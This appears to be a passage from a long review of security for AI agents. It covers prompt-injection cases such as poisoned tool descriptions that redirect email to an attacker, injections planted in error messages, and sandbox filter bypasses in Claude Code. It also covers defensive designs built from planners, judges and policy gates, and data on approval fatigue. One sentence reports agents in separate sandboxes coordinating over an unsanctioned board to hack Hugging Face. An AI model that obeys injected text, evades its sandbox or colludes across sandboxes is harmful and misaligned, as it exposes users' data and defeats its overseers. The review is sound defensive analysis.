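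*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The company's research and development agents may contact only Anthropic, the code-hosting site GitHub and the project-management service Linear. Outsiders can hold accounts on all three, so the list of approved services alone wouldn't stop an agent from uploading data to someone else's account.

Engineers can make the same mistake with a list of commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran certain commands without asking the user because Anthropic had classed them as safe. Some were network diagnostic tools, which can also send data to an outside server. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger proposed removing four of these tools from the list so that the user would have to confirm each use. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly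 broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1, or high.

Narrower rules can have gaps too. Anthropic's chat assistant may open a web address only if the user typed it or the search tool returned it. This should prevent an injection from getting the assistant to open a made-up address that contains private data. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a gap in this design.

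### Approvals and signatures

ForcedLeak worked because a name could stay the same while its owner changed. Users who approve an agent's tools face a similar problem. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each tool comes with a description, which the model reads to learn how to use it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) warned that a service could change this description after the user had approved the tool.

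Users might not have noticed a malicious description. Invariant tested Cursor, a popular coding tool, and found that its confirmation window left out part of the data the agent was about to send. In a second test, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious tool that supposedly added numbers. The malicious tool's description included false instructions for using the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

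Invariant advised developers to record a hash of each description and check it before every use. This check would catch later changes, but a description that was malicious from the start would pass. For the email attack, Invariant recommended limits on what one service's tools can do to another's.

In July 2025, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied approval of a tool to the tool's name. Anyone who could edit a project's shared files could get approval for a harmless command and later replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would then run the new command every time the user opened the project, without asking again. Cursor has since been updated to require new approval for any change to the configuration, even an added space. This closes the gap, but users also have to approve harmless edits and may stop reading the requests.

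A software supply-chain attack on May 11, 2026, produced malicious packages with valid attestations, which are cryptographic records of the repository and automated process a package came from. The attackers published altered versions of 42 JavaScript packages from TanStack, an open-source project, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used attestation standard, explains that the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's genuine release process. That code took the temporary credential that identifies the process and used it to publish the packages.

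The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so even a strict check for those names would have accepted the packages. In the experiment by Louck and colleagues, a valid signature at least showed that the publisher had made the false claim, whereas TanStack's attestations didn't show that TanStack had decided to publish anything. A coding agent that relied on attestations would have installed the malicious versions, although the attack wasn't aimed specifically at AI agents.

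The SLSA project argues that a build system at the third level of its standard would have blocked this route. Such a system must stop one build from altering files that another will use and keep signing credentials out of a build's reach. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument seems right for this attack. The project also concedes that no attestation can establish whether the code that ran was what the developers intended to run.

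Other evidence could have exposed the attack. Both runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test step caught a problem after the packages were out. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Such an alert relies on a fact the attackers didn't control, like the company's own record of refund approvals.

### Sandboxes

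Claude Code's network sandbox filters all outgoing traffic and is meant to block every site that isn't on the user's list. In early versions, users who left the list empty to block everything got no effective filtering. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* attributes this to a bug in the sandbox's logic. A developer could have found the bug by leaving the list empty and trying to open a website from inside the sandbox.

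Anthropic fixed the bug on November 26, 2025, 37 days after it made the sandbox generally available. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports researcher Aonan Guan's complaint that Claude Code's users got no warning. The public advisory named only a software library inside Claude Code, and Guan says most users have never heard of that library. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of only 1.8. The score may be low because an open network does no harm until something, such as an injection, makes the agent send data out.

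Guan found a second flaw: the filter and the operating system read certain malformed site names differently, so the filter could approve one site while the computer connected to another. This flaw was in the sandbox for 162 days, from its release until March 31, 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it on April 3. A proof about the written policy would have missed both flaws, because they were in the code that applied the policy.

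METR and Redwood Research found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their investigation.

Companies that run several agents also have to keep their settings consistent. In Maiti's group of nine agents, an audit by an AI agent found 12 access keys in one agent's startup file. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the same machine could read, and engineers had applied some protections to only some of the machines. The audit found four high-severity problems over a 90-day deployment. Maiti designed the system and is an executive in the industry, so this is not an independent assessment. But the faults are ordinary, and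 companies without such an audit may well have them too.

### Model judgment

The models' own judgment stopped these attacks only some of the time. Rehberger's upload attack worked on his first try. Claude then refused similar texts for a long while, apparently because the attacker's visible key looked suspicious, but complied again once he made the request look more routine. In his earlier test of Claude Code, the model refused to contact sites associated with security testing but contacted an unfamiliar one. Both results fit Ye and colleagues' view that models recognize known attacks rather than the source of an instruction, although two anecdotes can't establish it.

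A model has even less reason to object when the harmful request comes from the user. Anthropic has described a test in which a user passed an attacker's instruction directly to the agent. According to Forkast, the agent read the user's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to distrust tool results doesn't prevent this, because the instruction arrives in the user's message, which has authority. A network rule could have blocked the transfer if the outside address wasn't on its list of allowed addresses.

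In August 2026, a researcher misled Claude Code while it was summarizing a web page, as The Register and The Next Web (*A researcher hijacked Claude Code*) reported. But Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that the agent had not followed any instructions from the site.

Experiments on coding products show more clearly how such judgment fails. In October 2026, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied agents that work on one part of a program while an attacker controls another part, such as a server. The server may legitimately report its own errors, but it has no authority over files on the developer's machine. The researchers placed the same malicious text in three positions and measured how often the agent acted on it:

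| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a file written beforehand | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In an error message caused by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The text was identical each time, so the difference comes from where in the task it appeared. Programmers normally do what an error message suggests, and the models seem to have learned to do the same without checking whether the server had a legitimate reason to give that advice. The attacks also succeeded 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Those products blocked several of the original attacks, which explicitly named sensitive commands or files, but many of these worked after the researchers described the same operations in more general terms.

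### What incident reports leave out

Most of the cases so far are demonstrations by researchers who told the company before they told the public, so these cases aren't evidence that criminals were using the attacks. Tenable, for example, states that nobody exploited the Cursor flaw before its disclosure.

There are exceptions, such as the TanStack attack, which spread real malware. In another 2026 case, a hacker tricked an automated, Claude-based process at the coding tool Cline into installing the agent OpenClaw on people's computers. In *The AI security nightmare is here and it looks suspiciously like lobster*, Hart calls this funny as a stunt but a sign of what is to come. The hacker could have used the same access to install something worse.

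Attackers also plant injections on ordinary websites. In August 2026, The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, published a user's report that a well-known site had served an injection to Claude Code, which refused to follow it. This confirms that agents encounter injections outside tests, but one report is not enough to estimate how often.

To estimate the risk from the open web, a company would need to know what share of pages contain injections and what share of those injections work on its agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one page in 100,000 contains an injection and the company's agents read 50,000 pages a day. They would encounter one injection every two days on average. If one in 200 worked, the company would suffer a successful attack about once every 400 days. A survey of web pages can measure only how many pages contain injections. It also would not cover attacks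 emailed directly to the company, as in EchoLeak.

Incident reports supply neither figure. Reddy and Gujral report that over 10,000 businesses were using Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024, but we can't infer from this how many malicious emails Copilot read. A product with ten published flaws may have attracted more researchers than a product with one. Several of the cases here involve Anthropic, but that doesn't mean its agents are less secure than those of companies whose flaws nobody has published.

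Successful attacks may also leave no visible trace. The EchoLeak email instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, and the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft could search its own records for signs of exploitation, but most of its customers probably could not. In the Claude Code case, Guan points out that a team using the faulty setting had no way to know that its sandbox was effectively off. An agent's mistaken belief is even harder to notice. If the refund assistant accepts a forged approval, its log shows an ordinary refund to a traveller, and the company finds out only if somebody asks the department head.

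Failures of model judgment are also less likely to be recorded. Vulnerability databases list software faults with an affected version and a repaired one, a format that suits an expired domain or a broken filter but not a model that trusts an email it shouldn't. Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report, saying it considered the matter a model safety issue, which its vulnerability program excluded. It later called this a process mistake. Other reports may have stayed closed, so the large share of allowlist and sandbox failures among published cases is poor evidence that constraints fail more often than judgment.

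Past incidents may also understate future damage. In 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* said that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine at the company. Anthropic believes better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that the harm a single failure could do keeps growing.

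### Diagnosis and repair

Published dates allow a rough comparison of how long each repair took. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* gives the dates for ForcedLeak. For the upload flaw in Claude, Apostol (2026) reported on January 16 that Anthropic was still working on Cowork's update (*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

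| Failure | From report to repair | How a tester can check the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor's approvals | July 16 to July 29, 2025 (13 days) | Edit an approved tool and see whether Cursor asks again |
| ForcedLeak | July 28 to September 8, 2025 (42 days) | Look up who owns each listed domain |
| EchoLeak | January to May 2025 (about four months) | See whether any listed service forwards requests |
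| Uploads to another Claude account | From October 25, 2025, and unfinished on January 16, 2026 (at least 83 days) | Try an upload with another account's key |
| A model that obeys outside text | No final repair | Measure the success rate of many attacks |

Companies did not always repair constraints quickly, but the delay rarely came from diagnosing the problem. Rehberger had already proposed in an October report that the sandbox allow uploads only to the logged-in user's account, which is essentially what Anthropic later built. Invariant had published the remedy for Cursor's flaw three and a half months before Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw.

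A constraint can fail for a long time before anyone notices. The two faults in Claude Code's sandbox were simple to describe, yet they lasted 37 and 162 days. Companies can catch such faults sooner by testing constraints regularly. For instance, a program inside the sandbox could try to reach a forbidden site every day, and a single successful connection would prove that the sandbox had failed.

Early detection doesn't end the work either. TanStack says a researcher at the security company StepSecurity publicly identified the malicious packages within 20 minutes. TanStack then marked them as unsafe and asked the package registry to remove them. But anyone who had installed one that day had to assume the attackers had their passwords and keys. Three weeks later, on June 1, outside investigators began examining the logs of Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the same attack. They found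 no evidence of tampering with the code it delivers to users.

When an agent relies on model judgment, researchers can often see immediately that an attack has worked, but explaining why or confirming a repair is much harder. Claude began refusing Rehberger's attack, but a differently worded version succeeded, so the refusals did not show that the problem was fixed. Charikov and colleagues could confirm Cursor's repair by making small edits and seeing whether the approval request appeared, but a developer who retrains a model has no check that quick.

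A quick change to the model's instructions can also cause new failures. When Fu and colleagues tried to protect their coding agents this way, general warnings did little, while explicit restrictions stopped many attacks but made the agents refuse a substantial amount of legitimate work. Fu and colleagues suggest that software should instead check whether the source of a message has authority over the action it requests. Under this rule, a server could report its own error but not tell the agent to change the permissions on a developer's files.

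Salesforce and Anthropic instead closed the route by which data could leave, which Willison described as the usual response. This doesn't stop an attacker who wants a false refund, because that attack doesn't require sending data out.

These intervals come from a handful of cases, and companies have more reason to publish dates for flaws they have fixed than for those they haven't. The intervals also don't measure how widely each repair applies. Microsoft's repair of Copilot in May 2025 didn't protect Claude's default allowlist, which let data out through a permitted service five months later. A developer who trains a more resistant model can improve every product that uses it, but can't give the operators of those products a list of the attacks that will still work.

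## Designs that combine fixed rules with model judgment

A model might recognize whether an unfamiliar web address belongs to the billing service when a fixed rule can't, but an attacker who writes the page the model reads can trick it into accepting the wrong address. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore use a model for judgments that nobody can write as rules, and ordinary software to limit what the model reads and what its decisions can cause. The designs differ in which component reads text an attacker may have written, which decisions fixed code makes, and which attacks remain possible.

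### Planner, approver, executor and gate

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, proposed a general architecture of this kind in March 2026. They argue from examples and report no measurements. They separate an agent's plan, which describes how it may complete the task, from its policy, which states what it may do along the way. The agent then works in a loop:

1. A planner, usually a language model, turns the user's request into a plan and a policy.
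2. An approver, usually another model, reviews both and sends back anything unreasonable. It can also ask the user.
3. An executor, also a model, turns the next step of the plan into a tool call.
4. A policy gate allows or blocks the call. The gate can be ordinary software, a model or a mixture of the two.
5. The executor receives the tool's result or the gate's refusal and reports to the planner, which may propose a new plan and policy.

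The executor reads whatever the tools return, so an attacker's text can influence its reports to the planner. CaMeL prevents this by removing those reports, but an agent without them could never recover when a billing address has been retired. Xiang and colleagues keep the reports and restrict what the approver sees.

They call for a bounded judge, a model that makes one narrow security decision from restricted, structured information. In the billing example, the planner proposes replacing the old address with a new one and changing the code that reads the reply. Software can list these changes exactly, but it can't tell whether the new address serves the task or adds a risky source of data. The judge can decide this from the list of changes and a record of earlier steps, without seeing the documentation page. An attacker who planted the address controls its spelling but can't show the judge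 a paragraph arguing that it is safe.

Designers can also restrict the form of a judgment. In *ActGov* (2026), fixed rules decide on each tool call using recorded facts, and any fact that needs interpretation must take its value from a finite list. Rules that deny a call or require approval outrank rules that allow it. A wrong value can still lead to a wrong decision, but it can't carry a new instruction.

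Xiang and colleagues accept that relying on a learned judge rules out a complete guarantee of security. They point out that a human assistant may fall for a phishing email but wouldn't obey an order in an unrelated social media post. They aim to block low-effort attacks and ensure that any successful attack requires a lot of effort.

### Recognizing an instruction and deciding to follow it

A model normally recognizes an instruction and decides to follow it in one step, which leaves nothing for anyone to inspect. Xiang and colleagues propose splitting the two. The model first states every instruction it intends to follow. Software then searches the trusted and untrusted parts of the context for the same words to find out where each instruction came from. What happens next depends on the operating mode:

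- In the strictest mode, the software blocks every instruction from an outside source.
- In the second mode, the user has to confirm each outside instruction, or each one of a sensitive kind.
- The third mode reduces the number of questions. Before opening a source, the agent predicts whether it should contain instructions at all. A software library's "get started" page should, for example. The software rejects instructions from any source that shouldn't have them, and a bounded judge reviews the others, seeing only a structured record of the task and the proposed new step.

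The agent makes its prediction before it reads the page, so the page can't influence it.

Xiang and colleagues expect that training a model to report instructions will be easier than training it to ignore all malicious ones, and will do less harm to its ordinary work. Nobody has tested this in their architecture. An attacker could order the model to keep its intentions secret. Xiang and colleagues reply that the software can trace this order like any other instruction, but it can do so only if the model reports the order, and a model that obeys it won't. A search for matching words could also miss an instruction that the model has paraphrased.

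The split does let a company respond to the whole source. A model trained to resist injections may skip the malicious sentence and keep using the rest of the page. A person who found a hidden instruction in an invoice would probably stop trusting the amount billed as well, and Xiang and colleagues think agents should often do the same.

They also suggest having a model write a check that ordinary software runs. Suppose a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its investor page. The model writes a short program, called a validator, that takes the figure only from the revenue cell of the right table, accepts only digits, commas and full stops, and records where on the page it found the figure. Injected text in the surrounding paragraphs has no effect, provided the model didn't read those paragraphs while writing the program. An attacker who can edit the table can still supply a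 false figure.

### A bug report with a script to run

Xiang and colleagues also describe a case that their design can't resolve without outside help. A developer asks a coding agent to investigate a new GitHub bug report and propose a fix. The report's steps for reproducing the bug include downloading and running a script. The script might be a legitimate test, or it might steal passwords from the developer's machine.

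The planner sees only the developer's request. It might plan to read the report, reproduce the bug, find the cause and draft a fix, under a policy that lets the agent read the code, run the project's tests and edit files. The approver has no reason to object. The executor then reads the report and states that it intends to download and run the script. Software finds those words in the report, which an outsider wrote.

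In the strictest mode, the software blocks the step. The agent can still try to reproduce the bug from the description, but it will fail if it needs test files that only the script supplies. In the second mode, the developer decides, though Xiang and colleagues note that human programmers also run such scripts without checking them. In the third mode, the agent's prediction doesn't help, because bug reports normally contain instructions. The judge then sees a proposal to run a script to reproduce the bug, which is clearly relevant to the task, but the structured record doesn't show what the script does.

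The judge lacks the fact it needs, as it would with a forged refund approval. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the company or the developer has to settle such cases, for example with a rule that the agent never runs code from the internet without explicit approval. They don't discuss sandboxes, but a sandbox would help here. If it contained no passwords and had no network connection, the agent could test the bug there and the script would have nothing to steal.

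OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) works through a similar case, in which text in a code repository tells an agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Fixed package and repository policies should block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the product. It may still waste time or suggest harmful code, but the damage doesn't reach the live system.

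### Policies written before the agent reads anything

A model can also make its security judgment before any attacker's text arrives. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a framework built at Google. A model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and some context the developer has chosen to trust, such as the names of the user's folders. It writes a policy for that one task, with a reason for each rule, and ordinary code enforces the policy. Unlike Progent's rules, the policy doesn't change as the agent works.

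In their example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The model's policy amounts to this:

```
send_email:    allow if the sender is alice,
               the recipient is at work.com,
               and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email:  never allow
```

The agent still reads every email, so a prompt injection can take it over. The hijacked agent couldn't write to an outside address or delete anything, but it could send any message to any colleague under an "urgent" subject line, because no rule covers the body of the email.

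Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype using Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 office tasks and averaged the results over five runs. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
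| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, and blocked it in every other task. This shows that a policy can adapt to the user's purpose, but one planted email is weak evidence of how well Conseca would resist a determined attacker. Some tasks failed because the policy blocked harmless commands it didn't account for, such as creating an empty file for a summary.

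A policy written this early can't account for the requests in the manager's email. Attackers can also exploit the trusted context. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to hold instructions, and their prototype treats file names as trusted even though an outsider may have chosen them. The prototype also checks each action separately, so a policy that lets the agent send one email also lets it send a thousand.

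### Chrome, ChatGPT and the Rule of Two

Google's design for agents in the Chrome browser includes a model that judges actions within fixed limits. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the planning model is open to injection because it reads web pages. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered page, and can approve or veto the action. The planner tries again after a veto and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

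Similar checks, also isolated from web content, decide which sites the agent may read and which it may also click and type on. An agent hijacked while comparing recipes therefore couldn't open the user's email. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act.

Fixed code restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones and requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and describes work to detect these actions more accurately, so some of that protection depends on learned judgment. Google continuously attacks the system with automated tools but doesn't report in the post how often the attacks succeed.

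OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some manipulation will succeed. It describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which an email, disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, claimed that the assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about hiring procedures.

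OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker, so the employer's software caps the refunds. In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url checks whether information from the conversation would be sent to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. OpenAI says safety training already defeats most of the attacks it knows of, but publishes no figures for the training or for Safe Url.

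Spending caps don't prevent every kind of harm. In an example from OpenAI's enterprise guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorized. To prevent this, a rule would also have to distinguish routine invoices from new commitments.

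Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of abilities. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three:

- processing untrustworthy inputs
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating with the outside

An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. The rule extends Willison's test for data theft to cover changes such as payments. An email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The refund assistant reads strangers' emails, uses company systems and pays out money, so somebody would have to approve its payments.

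An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, permanently loses its ability to communicate, and then gains access to internal systems. Any injection it picked up while browsing could still influence it, but the agent couldn't send out what it found in those systems.

Meta supports the rule with examples but no measurements. Applying the rule requires no model, but Meta plans to research having oversight agents do the approving. A learned model would then judge the cases where an agent has all three abilities.

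| Design | What reads attacker-written text | What rules outside the model decide | Route left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's architecture | The executor | Where an instruction came from, and whether a call breaks a written rule | A harmful step that looks relevant to the task |
| Conseca | The agent | Whether each call fits the policy | Anything a mistaken policy permits |
| Chrome | The planner and a classifier that screens pages | Which model-written addresses may open, and when listed sites need confirmation | False content on a site that the task requires |
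| ChatGPT | The agent | When information may leave without the user's consent | Harm that doesn't involve sending information out |
| Rule of Two | Any agent with the first ability | Which abilities a session combines | Harm that needs only two abilities, such as a false answer to the user |

### Two designs tested on changing tasks

*Trident* (late November 2026) presents a hybrid for tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. It uses three models: a planner that never reads untrusted text, a data model that reads that text but has no permissions, and a policy model that writes rules from trusted inputs only. Ordinary software, called the monitor, checks everything the three models produce.

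The planner can ask the data model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The monitor passes the answer on and charges its size to a budget. A yes or no costs one bit, and a choice among eight options costs three. Free text stays hidden behind a reference, much as in FIDES. A second budget covers signals that an attacker can trigger in other ways, such as a failed query. If the budgets are β and σ bits, then for fixed trusted inputs and fixed randomness, an attacker can choose among at most

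2^(β+σ)

observable runs of the agent. If both budgets are zero, there is only one possible run and the attacker can't change it. With a total of 16 bits there are up to 65,536. The bound doesn't measure harm, since a single bit can determine whether the agent pays a bill. Every call must therefore also pass a root policy that an administrator wrote beforehand. The proofs of both guarantees are in Lean and don't assume that any of the models behaves well.

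In the main example, a user's manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to deal with it and pay from the team account. The administrator allows payments of up to $5,000 to three suppliers on file. Before anyone opens the email, the policy model selects a ready-made rule that permits one such payment, with the account number left blank. The agent later learns from the email which supplier sent the bill. The monitor fills in the account number from the company's records, so an injected line with new bank details has no effect.

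The amount is harder to control because no trusted record contains it. An attacker could inflate the bill up to the cap, but the money would still go to one of the three suppliers. The user can lower the cap by stating a maximum in the request.

On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted content, agents using Trident completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. On average, they completed more than agents using CaMeL, Progent or FIDES. No tested attack, including those designed to exploit Trident's structure, succeeded when a person was available to approve calls outside the policy. Trident's developers built the benchmark for the kind of task their design handles, so the comparison favors it. They also concede that no policy can reliably separate the user's intentions from an attacker's when the user makes a request such as "do what Jane's email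 says."

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose et al., 2026) applies a similar restriction to teams of agents, some of which may be malicious. An agent that fails at its part of a task must pick a reason from a fixed list and can't explain the failure in its own words. The planner then repairs the plan using a fixed set of operations, and software checks the new plan against the policies.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for ControlValve, an earlier defense, and 35.0% for a system without defenses. It also finished more tasks than ControlValve without an attack (64.3% against 54.3%). Most of the remaining attacks got through because a malicious agent reported success but returned a bad result, so the planner detected no failure to repair. When Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks each result, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8% on both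 models they tested. This learned judge caught attacks that the fixed rules couldn't, but it has to assess material from the malicious agent, so an attacker can write that material to fool the judge.

### Whether a hybrid is only as strong as its model

The main objection to all these designs is that an attacker will target the learned part. Hiding the original text from the judge doesn't fully prevent this. DRIFT's judge doesn't see raw text either, and Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker may still steer the agent's earlier steps so that a harmful proposal looks like a natural continuation.

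Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, measured the weakness for models that write policies. Their system, CoDA, uses diffusion language models, which draft a whole output at once and refine it in stages. At each stage, software removes tool names and arguments that the policy forbids. As in Conseca, a model writes the policy from trusted information and never sees the attack. The researchers compared policies written in one attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 with policies that people had checked and revised over several rounds. An adaptive attacker had up to 100 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for AgentDojo's banking tasks with the DiffusionGemma model:

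| Policy | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tasks finished under adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.5% | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Checked by people | 0% | 0% | 44.4% |
| Written by a model | 1.3% to 1.5% | 9.0% to 12.5% | 50.7% to 54.9% |

The attacker couldn't change the policies, so the successes in the last row came from finding actions that the policies already permitted. These actions were probably permitted because CoDA's banking rule for recipients applies only if the user's request or a trusted record supplies a permitted recipient. If the request just says to pay the bill in a file, the rule doesn't apply. In the other three AgentDojo environments, no adaptive attack got past any of the model-written policies.

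These figures support the objection, since the model's mistakes did become security holes. But even the worst model-written policy cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths. People can also read such a policy and correct it before the agent starts, which they can't do with a judgment the model makes while reading an email. The zero for the checked policies is a best case, because Cardei and colleagues refined some of them using results from development tests. They don't present these policies as something a company could deploy at scale. The stricter policies also blocked some legitimate work.

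Defenders of bounded judges reply that the judge has a much narrower task than the agent. Xiang and colleagues argue that training a model to assess lists of proposed changes would be far easier than training it to resist every possible text in every possible task. That is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce. Wen and colleagues report that AGENTSYS, in which a validator reviews compact records of tool calls, held up against adaptive attackers, but much of that resistance came from isolation.

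Limiting what the judge sees can also hide useful evidence. A forged email with odd wording looks different from a genuine one, but the two may become identical once software has reduced each to a tool, a recipient and an amount. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that summarizing evidence can never make two cases easier to tell apart, so a perfect judge would do at least as well with the full email. Real models are far from perfect when an attacker writes what they read, and the designers are betting that shielding the judge from the attacker's text helps it more than the missing information hurts it.

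The judge can make up for some of the loss by using trusted information. Copty and colleagues found, in tests on completed AgentDojo runs, that the agent's raw configuration alone improved a detector about half as much as the structured profile did. A judge that sees only a proposed payment would similarly do better if it knew the company's refund rules.

A second check also helps less if the same text fools both models. Suppose an injection misleads the executor 10% of the time and the judge approves 10% of harmful proposals. Then 1% of attacks succeed if the errors are independent, but 10% succeed if the judge errs on exactly the same cases. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, emails written to fool one company's model often fooled others too, so a second model reading the same email may add little protection. A judge that never sees the email can't be misled by its wording, but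 it may still approve a payment that looks routine.

Fixed limits also reduce the damage when the model misjudges an input. In an invented example, an agent without limits falls for 2% of attempts to steal $50,000, so its expected loss is $1,000 per attempt. If fixed code caps each payment at $500, an agent that falls for 20% of attempts has an expected loss of only $100 per attempt. The total must also be capped, or the attacker will send more emails. Trident's policies can therefore count payments and compare each call with earlier ones.

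A payment cap is less protective when the agent's ordinary work includes large payments. If a company's suppliers send invoices for $200,000, the cap has to allow payments of that size, and the company can lose $200,000 in a single payment if the model accepts one convincing forgery.

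## Overseeing agents that make more trust decisions than people can check

Several hybrid designs hand a decision to a person when neither the rules nor the model can settle it. That helps only if the person examines the request. Usage records from coding agents show that people rarely refuse these requests, and experiments suggest that many don't read them closely.

### What people approve

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands. They accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they engage more with a proposal they can read and judge.

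Anthropic measured attention directly by having a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

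The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on real projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated reviewer. Still, developers describe similar habits in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than other developers (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each group used agents.

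Many approval requests also give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes 31 to requests that showed a command without its effects. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever that script contains.

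Tired users often write a rule so that the agent stops asking. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

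### Longer runs and fewer questions

Agents also work longer without anyone stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of Claude Code's turns lasted under about 45 seconds, a figure that hardly changed over several months. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

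New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible for an agent that visibly goes off course, but a user watching the refund assistant would have no reason to interrupt it as it paid a well-forged claim.

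A sandbox reduces the number of questions without asking anyone to trust the model more, because the agent can work freely inside it. Anthropic found in internal use that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. OpenAI gives a more detailed breakdown for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happens to 10,000 typical actions inside the company:

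| Stage | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Needed to leave the sandbox and went to a reviewing model | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewing model | 713 |
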